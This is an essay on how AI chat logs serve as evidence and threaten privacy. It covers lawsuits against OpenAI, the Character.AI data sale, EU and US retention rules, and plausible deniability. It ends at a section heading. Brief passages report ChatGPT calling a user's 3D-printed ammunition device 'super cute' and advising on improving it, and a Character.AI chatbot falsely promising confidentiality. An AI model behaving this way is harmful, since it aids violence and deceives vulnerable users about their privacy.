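| British Columbia's privacy law protects the data | The reference to this law was "vague", and nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month |

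Corley also found a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the messages. She allowed the redaction of specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and of references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. The plaintiffs had also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but she refused. She wrote that a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

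The order set 8 December for the release of the plaintiffs' complaints and briefs, which quote the chats. It is narrower than some headlines suggested because it does not cover the complete logs. Those are in a separate exhibit, and the parties still have to argue over how much of it to seal.

The chats let the plaintiffs test claims by OpenAI that they would otherwise have to take on trust. On 7 December the company asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, citing the same logs. It said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These counts mean little without ChatGPT's other responses. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. If that is accurate, one such answer could matter more than hundreds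 of refusals. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, but checking either side's selections requires the complete log.

Dates and usage records could also help settle a dispute about OpenAI's updates in the autumn of 2025. The plaintiffs claim that the updates made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about them and said she would switch to another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

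But the conversations can't show why OpenAI's staff decided against calling the police. The plaintiffs need the company's internal records for that, and Lee writes that British Columbia's privacy commissioner is reportedly seeking those too. Logs also can't settle whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone. The company argues that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

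The chats expose the mental health and violent sexual fantasies of someone who described herself as a minor and can no longer object. They also mention living people, and the plaintiffs asked for redactions on their behalf. These people may not know that the sealed messages mention them, so they can hardly object to their release. The judge's observation that nobody had asserted a privacy interest is therefore unconvincing in their case.

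Eight people died and a company is accused of contributing to their deaths, so the case for disclosure is about as strong as it could be. A judge might well protect an ordinary user's chats more carefully. The finding on the Stored Communications Act could have wider effects. Corley decided only that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applied, but if other courts conclude that it doesn't cover chatbots at all, users will lose one of the main US limits on what a provider may disclose.

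### Buyers and thieves

When an AI provider goes bankrupt, its users' conversations may be among its most valuable assets. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026. At least seven families had sued it over suicides or mental health harms they blamed on its chatbots. The company then put its platform up for auction, including users' chat histories. The histories came from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

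California's attorney general said that each chat was linked to a user's profile and that the sale would include risk scores the company had given to users it flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Such scores are useful evidence of what a provider knew about a user in danger, but a buyer could also use them to identify its most vulnerable customers.

Many users had reason to expect their chats to stay private. A Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist told testers from two consumer groups that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to a court notice by the states cited in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). However, the privacy policy allowed Character.AI to transfer personal information if the company was sold. Smalley reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office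 called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that Character.AI had updated it in July, while already looking for a buyer. Without the logs, a user would struggle to prove that a chatbot had promised them confidentiality.

The first announced bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated the day before Character.AI selected it. The company tried to keep its backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure, revealing the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The deal needed a court order to transfer the chats without asking users for consent again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

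More than 40 attorneys general objected. The court ordered an independent privacy expert, called a consumer privacy ombudsman, to report on any proposed sale, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Oregon's attorney general warned that a buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data. Saubestre, however, thinks the old privacy policy would still bind the buyer, but that users might accept worse terms in exchange for incentives.

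Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says it is not selling to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the platform and users will keep their chat histories. The sale also excludes the accounts of under-18s, though the account of a child who passed as an adult might still be included. The sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

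The company is right that many users want their old conversations, and deleting everything would also destroy evidence of what its chatbots told children. But neither reason requires giving the new owner the conversations of people who have stopped using the service and have no complaint against it.

Thieves can obtain logs without anyone's approval, sometimes without even breaking in. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, some with users' chats in plain text. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it, but Wiz couldn't rule out that someone else had found it first.

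### When a log protects privacy

Logs that record who has read a sensitive file can also protect people from exposure. The European Court of Human Rights case *I v. Finland* (2008) concerned a hospital that lacked such a log. The applicant, a nurse with HIV, was a patient at the public hospital where she worked. In 1992 she began to suspect that colleagues knew her diagnosis. At the time, hospital staff could freely open the patient register, including the records of people they weren't treating.

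When a patient in Finland asked who had read her file, the hospital couldn't answer. Its system showed only the five most recent consultations, listed by department instead of by person, and deleted even this information once the file was returned to the archive. The courts rejected her claim for damages because she couldn't prove that anyone had read the file unlawfully.

The European court found that Finland had violated her right to respect for her private life. The court considered it unfair to make her prove the intrusion when the hospital's poor record-keeping had left her without evidence. It also said that the hospital should have prevented unauthorised access, and did not treat logging alone as sufficient.

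A person may also want to see an existing log. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in a 2023 case about Pankki S, a Finnish bank. A man who had been both an employee and a customer of the bank learned that other staff had looked at his customer data in late 2013. He asked who they were, when they had looked and why. The bank said it had been investigating a possible conflict of interest between him and a customer he advised, but it refused to name the employees.

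The court decided that EU data protection law entitled him to the dates and purposes of the consultations. He could get the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions only if they were essential for exercising his rights, and the employees' own rights had to be taken into account. This is a reasonable compromise when staff are doing their jobs. It is less satisfactory for someone who suspects that her ex-husband, who works at the bank, has been checking her balance. An entry such as "12 November, account review" wouldn't show whether it was him, so she would have to argue that the exception applied to her.

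These access logs largely avoid the mismatch in AI logs because they record the conduct of the people who have power over the data, and the person whose data was accessed can use the log against those people. They also need to record very little content. The same approach would suit logging access by the people who review chatbot conversations. The Pankki S ruling did not depend on the organisation being a bank, so a ChatGPT user in the EU could plausibly ask OpenAI when its reviewers had opened a conversation and why.

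An access log can still reveal a secret by itself. If the hospital had kept a proper log, an entry showing that the infectious-diseases clinic had opened the nurse's file would have revealed much of what she was trying to hide.

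## How long logs must be kept and when they must be deleted

Deleting a log stops anyone from stealing it, selling it or obtaining it through the courts, but also from using it as evidence. Some laws therefore set a minimum retention period and others set a maximum, and both can apply to the same entry. In the EU, the minimum for AI systems comes mainly from the AI Act, and the maximum comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

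### The AI Act's six-month minimum

The AI Act imposes logging duties only on high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, judging whether someone can repay a loan, marking exams and recognising faces from a distance. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The marketplace's refund agent falls under neither annex, so the Act would not require a log of the €480 refund. It also does not require logs of most conversations with general-purpose chatbots.

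Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify when a system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it once it is on the market, and help the deployer monitor it in use. For most of these systems, the Article sets no further logging requirements, which is why the draft logging standards matter.

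It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a police database. That log must include at least:

- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input, such as a face, that produced a match
- the people who verified the result

If the police stop a man because of a false match, he could use these entries to find out which image the software matched and who confirmed it. The list doesn't require the faces of passers-by who matched nobody, which keeps thousands of people out of the log. But if the software fails to recognise a wanted man, the log may hold no trace of the mistake.

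Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

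Six months is the minimum, so a university that lets students appeal their marks for a year should arguably keep its exam-marking logs for a year. A deployer must keep only the logs "under its control". If a hiring system runs on the provider's servers, the employer may hold few of the logs, and an applicant who writes only to the employer may get very little.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed this to 2 December 2027. For Annex I systems, the date is now 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, someone rejected by a hiring system has to rely on other laws, including the GDPR.

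### The GDPR's limits

Under the GDPR's storage-limitation principle, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs them for its stated purposes. The regulation sets no fixed maximum, so the organisation chooses the period, has to tell people what it is or how it will be decided, and must be able to defend the choice to a regulator. Anonymous data are exempt, but removing the names from a chat log often isn't enough to make it anonymous.

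The GDPR's accountability principle also requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it follows the rules, so it needs records, even of deletions. A company that erases someone's file will usually want to keep a short note of when the person asked and when it complied.

People can ask an organisation to erase their data, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim.

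The AI Act's six-month retention period applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply when another law requires the data to be kept, so neither law settles which one prevails. The most workable reading is that logs must be kept for the six months, because the GDPR sets no shorter period, but that the GDPR limits what goes into them. An employer would then have to keep an entry showing that its system had rejected an applicant, but wouldn't need to copy the whole CV into every entry. The courts haven't had to decide this because the logging duties don't apply yet.

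### Digital Rights Ireland and blanket retention

EU law also limits how much retention a legislature can demand. In 2006, after bombings in Madrid and London, the EU adopted a directive that made phone and internet companies keep data on everyone's communications for six months to two years, so that police could use it to investigate serious crime. The companies had to keep event data, such as who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of the communications.

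Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged the directive, and in April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down. The court accepted that the data could help the police, but objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to any crime, and made no exception for those with a duty of secrecy, such as lawyers and doctors. The directive didn't require a court or independent body to approve access, and it set the retention period without regard to how long each kind of data would be useful. The data didn't include the content of communications, but the judges thought it could still be harmful, because a full record of someone's contacts and movements reveals a great deal about their private life.

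Without blanket retention, police might not have the data they need to investigate a serious crime. Phone data kept under Ireland's version of the directive helped to convict Graham Dwyer of murder in 2015. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled in his case that EU law forbids general retention of such data, even to fight serious crime, but it left Irish courts to decide whether the evidence could be used. The Irish Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 2024.

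The AI Act's logging rules are much easier to defend than the old directive. They apply to particular high-risk uses, and their main purpose is to check on the system rather than the people whose data it processes. A law that made chatbot providers keep everyone's conversations in case the police needed them would be harder to defend than the directive, because it would also cover content, which the directive did not.

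### A rejected job applicant

Suppose that in 2028 an employer uses an AI system to score CVs, and the system rejects a 54-year-old applicant. Three months later, she asks the employer to erase her data. Eight months after the rejection, she learns that everyone the employer hired was under 35, and she complains of age discrimination.

In month three, the employer can probably refuse to erase the log, because the AI Act requires it to keep the log for at least three more months. That doesn't justify keeping her other data. If her CV is also on a list of people to contact about future vacancies, for example, the employer should delete it from there.

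From month six, the employer needs another reason to keep the log, most likely that the applicant might sue. The strength of that reason depends on the country. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to raise a discrimination claim with the employer. That deadline has passed by month six, so the employer should delete the log, and her complaint in month eight comes too late anyway. In France, she has five years to sue, so the employer can justify keeping the log. But the AI Act doesn't require it to, and if the employer granted her deletion request in month six, she would still have a valid claim but would lose her best evidence.

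An applicant who had the employer delete her log might still win an age discrimination claim. Under EU equality law, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it didn't discriminate. The ages of the people it hired might be enough, and without the log the employer would struggle to show why its system had scored her low. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. It held that she had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that the company's refusal to give her any information could count as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. An employer that deleted a log at the applicant's request would have a much better reason for not providing information than that company did.

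The employer's best response in month three would be to warn her that the log might be evidence and offer to restrict it instead of deleting it. Under the GDPR, an organisation can store restricted data and use them for legal claims, but can do little else with them without the person's consent. Restriction would give her most of the privacy she wanted and keep the log available for her case.

US federal rules handle this timing better. Most private employers must keep job applications and related records for one year, and if someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case ends. The deadline for filing a charge is 180 days, or 300 days in most states. If she filed in month eight, around day 240, she would still meet the deadline in most states, and the records should still exist. The EU could get the same result by tying the minimum retention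 period for hiring logs to each country's deadline for complaints.

### Other retention periods

| Record | How long |
|---|---|
| Hiring records of most US private employers | 1 year, or until the case ends if someone files a charge |
| Data from automated hiring and employment systems in California | 4 years |
| Documentation under the US health privacy law, HIPAA | 6 years |
| First AI draft of a police report in California | As long as the final report |
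| ChatGPT conversations | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT's Temporary Chats | Normally up to 30 days |
| Claude conversations on consumer accounts | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them; up to 5 years if the user allows training on them |
| Gemini conversations | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; up to 3 years for those that human reviewers have seen |

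The rows for Claude and Gemini give the companies' policies as of late 2025. The HIPAA rule covers a hospital's security policies and its records of required actions. It doesn't clearly cover raw logs of who opened which file, though many hospitals keep those for six years to be safe. It also doesn't set how long medical records themselves must be kept, which the states decide.

Providers did not design the consumer defaults with disputes in mind. A user who deletes old chats to tidy up their chat list can delete the evidence of bad advice, and someone mentioned in another person's chat has no say in whether it is kept or deleted. Under some business customers' contracts, the provider keeps nothing.

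OpenAI's lawyers confirmed the company's 30-day period at a hearing in May 2026, according to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing the company. The publishers' lawsuit is the main test so far of what happens when a court wants a provider to keep logs that its users want deleted.

### An order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other publishers later brought similar cases. The publishers allege that the companies copied millions of articles to train AI models. They also allege that ChatGPT repeats passages from articles ("regurgitation") and fetches articles from the web to answer questions ("grounding"). OpenAI denies breaking the law and argues that its use of the articles is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. ChatGPT's logs are the best record of what it told people.

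In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep these logs. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats of users who had asked for deletion (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order*). On 13 May, however, she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The Southern District of New York rejected OpenAI's request to reconsider in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.16.25 Order* (2025), but left the company free to ask again.

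The order overrode the promise that deleted chats would disappear. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes the people affected as users "who have nothing to do with the lawsuit". That is a strong objection, because the order shared two of the features that the EU court had condemned in 2014. It covered people regardless of any connection to the dispute and made no exception for sensitive conversations. It also covered the content of chats. But the order was temporary and served one case, and the preserved chats didn't automatically go to the publishers.

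The publishers' best argument was that deleted chats might differ from those that were kept. Someone who used ChatGPT to read an article without paying might be more likely to delete the conversation or use a Temporary Chat. If so, regurgitation would look rarer in the surviving logs than it was, and examining more of those logs would not correct the error.

The publishers had also made a less intrusive proposal, that OpenAI search each month's logs for their articles before deleting the rest. OpenAI replied that it had no tool for this and that building one would be very expensive. The dispute later centred on whether that was true.

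OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the company still had to keep the data it had already set aside.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also asked to see a sample of 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal information removed, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI then declined to hand over all 20 million, and in November 2025 Wang ordered it to do so.

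OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that disclosure on this scale violated the rule that evidence-gathering must be proportionate to the needs of the case. It also argued that Wang had called users' privacy concerns sincere but minimised them. In a letter to the court, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy argument "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. Wang was sceptical too, and asked why OpenAI would have spent time and money removing personal details from 20 million conversations if it never meant to hand them over.

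On 5 January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's order. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also found no authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence.

This reasoning works better for the 20 million logs, which were meant to come from chats OpenAI had retained, than it would for chats that users had tried to delete. Under it, a provider's ordinary retention practices can also affect how strongly a court protects its users. Calling the users' disclosure voluntary is a little harsh, because they could not use ChatGPT without giving OpenAI their words.

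OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had removed personal details by making 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complain that this version still hides some of their own names and web addresses, which makes it hard to search for their articles.

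In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, in sets of 78 million and 10 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs dated from before the company installed a filter against regurgitation. OpenAI had argued that the sets were incomplete, unrepresentative and drawn from the same pool of conversations as the 20 million. In May it told the publishers that the larger set had been available for them to inspect since April 2025. The publishers replied that OpenAI had either failed to notice this or hidden it while fighting to withhold the same data.

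### When a court may presume the worst

In US federal courts, a party must preserve evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to a lawsuit, which can be before anyone sues. The party then has to suspend routine deletion of that evidence, a step called a litigation hold. Destroying the evidence, or failing to preserve it, is called spoliation.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies if a party should have kept the records, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace them. What the court may do then depends largely on the party's intent. Suppose the seller of the coffee grinder had sued the marketplace in a US federal court, and the refund log was gone:

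| How the marketplace lost the log | What the court may do |
|---|---|
| It deleted the log after 90 days under its normal schedule, and the seller first complained two months later | Usually nothing, because there was no duty to keep it |
| The seller's lawyer had already written, but nobody remembered to switch off the automatic deletion | If the loss harms the seller's case, take steps "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss |
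| A manager deleted the log so that the seller couldn't use it | Presume that the log was unfavourable to the marketplace, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or even decide the case for the seller |

The presumption in the last row is called an adverse inference. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), a federal appeals court in New York held that the party seeking it has to prove intent only on the balance of probabilities, but that negligence isn't enough.

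Requiring intent makes sense if the aim is to infer what a lost log contained. A deletion schedule removes helpful and harmful records alike, so a routine loss reveals little about their contents. A manager who deletes one particular log has probably read it, so that deletion is better evidence of what it contained. But the rule also benefits careless organisations, and any company that adopts a very short retention period before anyone threatens to sue. The European Court of Human Rights took a stricter approach in *I v. Finland*, where it held a hospital's poor access records against the state without asking whether anyone had meant to hide something.

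A court has wider powers when a party disobeys an order. Rule 37(b) then lets it treat disputed facts as proven or exclude evidence. The court doesn't have to find intent to impose these penalties, but intent affects how severe they are. In the OpenAI case, any deletion after 13 May 2025 may also have violated an order, which would give the court these wider powers.

### The July 2026 sanctions motion

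On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They want it to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs, and to find that ChatGPT's logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and grounding. They also want the jury told of these findings, and OpenAI to pay their legal costs. Their main allegations are:

- **False statements about searching.** OpenAI told the court that it couldn't readily search its logs for the publishers' articles. The publishers say that an internal programme called Project Giraffe had already built the tools for this, and that an OpenAI witness admitted it in April 2026.
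- **Lost logs.** They say that after the Times sued, OpenAI deleted billions of consumer chats and nearly all the logs of its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. It also compressed tens of billions of chats, which made them unsearchable.
- **Disobeying the preservation order.** They say that OpenAI continued to delete chats after 13 May 2025, including over a million that were meant to be in the 20 million sample, and replaced them with others.

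OpenAI denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the publishers of trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its formal response in August, the company said the publishers wanted an "end run around proving their case" and that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the disputed conduct routine in a large lawsuit. OpenAI also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's use of OpenAI's models.

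The allegation about the preservation order looks the strongest. Wang's instruction was explicit, and in February 2026 she said there was an "ongoing issue about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with". The publishers say the witness's testimony shows that OpenAI considered complying, decided it would be difficult and took no steps. But the key answers are blacked out in the public copy of the motion, so outsiders can't check that summary. If that summary is accurate, OpenAI breached the order by deleting some users' chats, as it had promised those users it would.

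The older deletions are weaker evidence of intent. OpenAI deleted many of these chats because users had asked it to or had chosen a mode that promised deletion, which is an innocent reason even if the company should have stopped. Compression also differs from destruction because OpenAI can restore a compressed chat, though at a cost. If OpenAI had the search tools it denied having, its explanation for not preserving the logs would be much less believable.

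Even if the publishers prove misconduct, the finding they want on regurgitation may be too strong. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or 0.00012%, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates. At that rate, ten billion conversations could still contain about 12,000 reproductions, but it is hard to call such a low rate "systematic".

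Replacing part of the sample probably didn't change this result much. OpenAI replaced about a million deleted chats and another 731,402 that it said were affected by a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10% of the sample, though these two figures come to about 9%. If the replaced chats contained regurgitation ten times as often as the rest, the original sample would have had around 20 more examples. This would nearly double the count, but the rate would still be only about 0.0002%. This calculation doesn't allow for further examples that the redactions could have hidden.

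The publishers have a better case on grounding, in which ChatGPT fetches articles from the web. The 88 million extra logs contain no such conversations, so the sample of 20 million is the publishers' main evidence of grounding, and they say that OpenAI's substitutions left these conversations underrepresented in it. A court could remedy this without overcorrecting by barring OpenAI from citing the sample as proof that grounding was rare.

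The court doesn't appear to have decided the motion. Wang told the parties in July to propose a timetable for their arguments, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026), and the motion was still pending when both sides asked for judgment without a trial on 4 September. OpenAI's list of developments in the case runs to 30 October and includes no ruling on sanctions, though the company chooses what to list. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the requests for judgment were also undecided in early November. The publishers say their grounding and regurgitation claims against OpenAI can't be decided until the court rules on the missing logs, so they have not asked for judgment on those claims.

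## What plausible deniability is and when it deserves protection

Plausible deniability is the ability to deny an act, or knowledge of it, because the available evidence doesn't settle the matter. For example, once a log is gone, each side in a dispute can claim that it would have proved them right, and nobody can disprove the claim. Plausible deniability has a bad reputation because governments have used it to hide crimes, but some designers of messaging apps and surveys create it on purpose to protect ordinary people.

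### How to measure a denial

The strength of a denial depends on how likely the evidence would be if the person did the act, compared with how likely it would be if they didn't:

evidence ratio = P(evidence, if they did it) ÷ P(evidence, if they didn't)

Multiplying the odds of guilt by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged, so the closer the ratio is to one, the more plausible the denial remains. For a missing log entry, the ratio is the share of events that the log fails to record.

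Suppose the marketplace knows that one of its ten employees approved a false refund but has no idea which. Its suspicion of employee-17 starts at 10%, or odds of one to nine. If all ten share an account called "support", an entry under that name is equally likely whether or not employee-17 did it, so the likelihood ratio is one and the suspicion stays at 10%.

Suppose instead that each employee has their own account, and the approval was logged under employee-17's. If employee-17 was guilty, there was a 99% chance of this entry. If a colleague was guilty, there was perhaps a 1% chance that they used employee-17's unlocked computer. The ratio is 99, and the suspicion rises to 92%.

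| Evidence ratio | Suspicion afterwards, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 53% | 91% |
| 99 | 92% | 99% |

The same evidence can leave one person with a plausible denial and another without one, because people already suspected the second. How certain the judge must be also depends on who is judging. An employer might dismiss someone who is 75% likely to be guilty, but a criminal court shouldn't convict even at 92%.

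A ratio of one protects a liar as much as an honest person. With the shared account, the guilty employee can deny issuing the refund, but the nine innocent ones can't prove they didn't issue it.

Deniability differs from secrecy, anonymity and privacy, though people often confuse them. Secrecy keeps the evidence from others. A secret order signed by a president protects the president only until somebody leaks it, whereas a deniable order doesn't implicate the president even if it leaks. Anonymity hides which member of a group acted. A person who uses a "support" account shared by ten people is anonymous, but loses that protection if the other nine have alibis. Privacy limits who may know something, however good the evidence is. A patient's medical file is private, but nobody who reads it will doubt the diagnosis.

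### Presidents and their subordinates

The political tradition of plausible deniability began with secret operations abroad. On 18 June 1948, the US National Security Council issued directive NSC 10/2, which told the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to plan such operations so that "if uncovered the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them", according to the US State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*. The denial was meant for foreign governments. The directive covered activities including propaganda, sabotage and help for resistance movements.

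In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated CIA plots to kill foreign leaders. It found that officials had extended the doctrine of plausible deniability to hide the decisions of presidents and their senior staff. According to the committee's *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, subordinates withheld details of operations from their superiors so that the superiors could deny them, and used euphemisms for what they did report.

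For example, in August 1960 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, cabled his officer in the Congo that the removal of Patrice Lumumba, the country's first prime minister, was "an urgent and prime objective". The officer could have read this as an instruction to drive Lumumba from office. Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, believed it was a roundabout way of saying that President Eisenhower wanted Lumumba dead. The CIA sent poison to the Congo, but a U.S. Senate report found no evidence that anyone used it. Congolese rivals killed Lumumba in early 1961.

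The committee thought it reasonable to infer that Eisenhower had authorised the plot. But several of his officials contradicted this and the meeting minutes were unclear, so it made no finding against him. A president who wanted a murder and a president who wanted a change of government might both have spoken of "removal", so the evidence ratio for that word is close to one.

Even a complete, tamper-evident log of every conversation would not have fully solved this problem, because officials disagreed about what the words meant. The committee found more documents from the time than it had expected, but they contained the same vague language. John McCone, who succeeded Dulles, wrote that phrases such as "dispose of Castro" meant overthrowing Cuba's communist government. Richard Helms, who ran covert operations under McCone, took them as authority to kill Fidel Castro.

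People whose job is to oversee others can also want deniability. *Church Committee Created*, a Senate history page, recounts that in 1973 the CIA's director offered to brief Senator John Stennis on a major operation. Stennis chaired the Armed Services Committee and was one of the people the CIA had to answer to. He told the director to go ahead with the operation but added, "I don't want to know."

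The Church Committee's *Findings and Conclusions* called the extended doctrine "the antithesis of accountability". To get round it, the report held that the presidents should have known of the plots, whether or not they did, and had to take ultimate responsibility. Ignorance is much less useful to leaders when a forum judges them by what they should have known. This approach resembles holding the whole marketplace liable for a refund without working out who was at fault.

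### Messages that convince only the recipient

Cryptographers began with a more sympathetic case, someone under pressure to reveal a message. Ordinary encryption doesn't help much here. An eavesdropper who has stored the encrypted message can later demand the original text and the random numbers used to encrypt it. The eavesdropper can then repeat the encryption to check whether the sender is telling the truth, because normally only one text will match.

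In 1997 Canetti, Dwork and colleagues, in *Deniable Encryption*, showed how a sender could invent false random numbers that make the stored message match a different text. Their basic method sends one bit, a 1 or a 0, at a time:

1. To send a 0, the sender picks a long number at random.
2. To send a 1, the sender picks a number from a special set. These numbers look random to everyone except the recipient, who has a secret key for recognising them.
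3. If someone later demands an explanation of a 1, the sender claims to have picked the number at random, which would make it a 0.

This lets the sender pass off a 1 as a 0 but not the reverse. A fuller version of the method works in both directions, but halving the chance that the adversary detects the lie roughly doubles the length of the encrypted message. Neither version helps if the adversary can search the sender's computer and find the original text.

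Because deniable encryption lets the sender open any message in several ways, they can't prove that they have opened it honestly, even if they want to. Canetti and colleagues suggest using it in electronic voting, because nobody will pay people for their votes, or punish them, if they can't prove how they voted. But being unable to prove honesty could be disastrous for a prisoner who has told the truth and whose interrogator doesn't believe it.

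*Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP* (Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer, 2004) proposes making online chats more like private conversations in person. If Alice tells Bob something in an empty room, Bob knows who said it but can't prove it to anyone else. If she instead sends him a message signed with the encryption program PGP, anyone can check the signature, so someone who hacks Bob's computer can prove that Alice wrote the message.

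Their alternative, off-the-record messaging, uses a shared key:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a secret key that nobody else knows.
2. Alice's software computes a short code from the message and the key, and sends both the message and the code.
3. Bob's software repeats the calculation. If the codes match, someone with the key wrote the message. Bob knows he didn't, so it was Alice.
4. If Bob shows the message to a judge, the code proves only that Alice or Bob wrote it, because Bob could have computed the code himself.
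5. After Bob has checked the message, Alice's software publishes the key it used for the code. From then on, anyone could have forged the message.

The code has an enormous evidence ratio for Bob, but a ratio of about one for the judge. A signed audit log, by contrast, is meant to convince people who weren't there. Borisov and colleagues accept that signatures are useful for contracts but argue that casual conversation shouldn't leave such lasting proof.

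### When the mathematics meets a judge

Signal and WhatsApp have brought deniable protocols to billions of people, but the protocols seem to make little difference in court. *Real-World Deniability in Messaging* (Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan, 2025) examined 140 Swiss court cases that used chat messages as evidence and found none in which deniability was considered. The paper also concludes that Signal doesn't offer deniability in practice when the whole system is considered, not only the protocol.

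Courts dealt with forged letters long before digital signatures were invented. Besides the code, a judge considers whether the same chat is on Alice's phone, whether it mentions things that only she knew, and whether Bob had the motive and skill to forge it. The code may contribute a likelihood ratio of one, but the other evidence can amount to a ratio of a hundred.

Ordinary people are hard to persuade too. *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?* (2023) surveyed 1,200 people about a courtroom scenario and found that denying a message without supporting evidence was ineffective. The denial worked much better if respondents learned of a tool for forging messages. A denial's success therefore depends partly on whether listeners know how easy forgery is, and AI-generated text and images may make people more willing to believe such denials.

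Software can also cast suspicion on the people it is meant to protect. *Wink* (2022), a design for deniable messaging on phones, assumes that everyone has it, because using a niche tool would draw suspicion. Suppose half of a country's dissidents use a deniable app but only 1% of other people do. Finding the app on someone's phone then has an evidence ratio of 50, even if the police can't read a single message.

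### Tossing coins before answering

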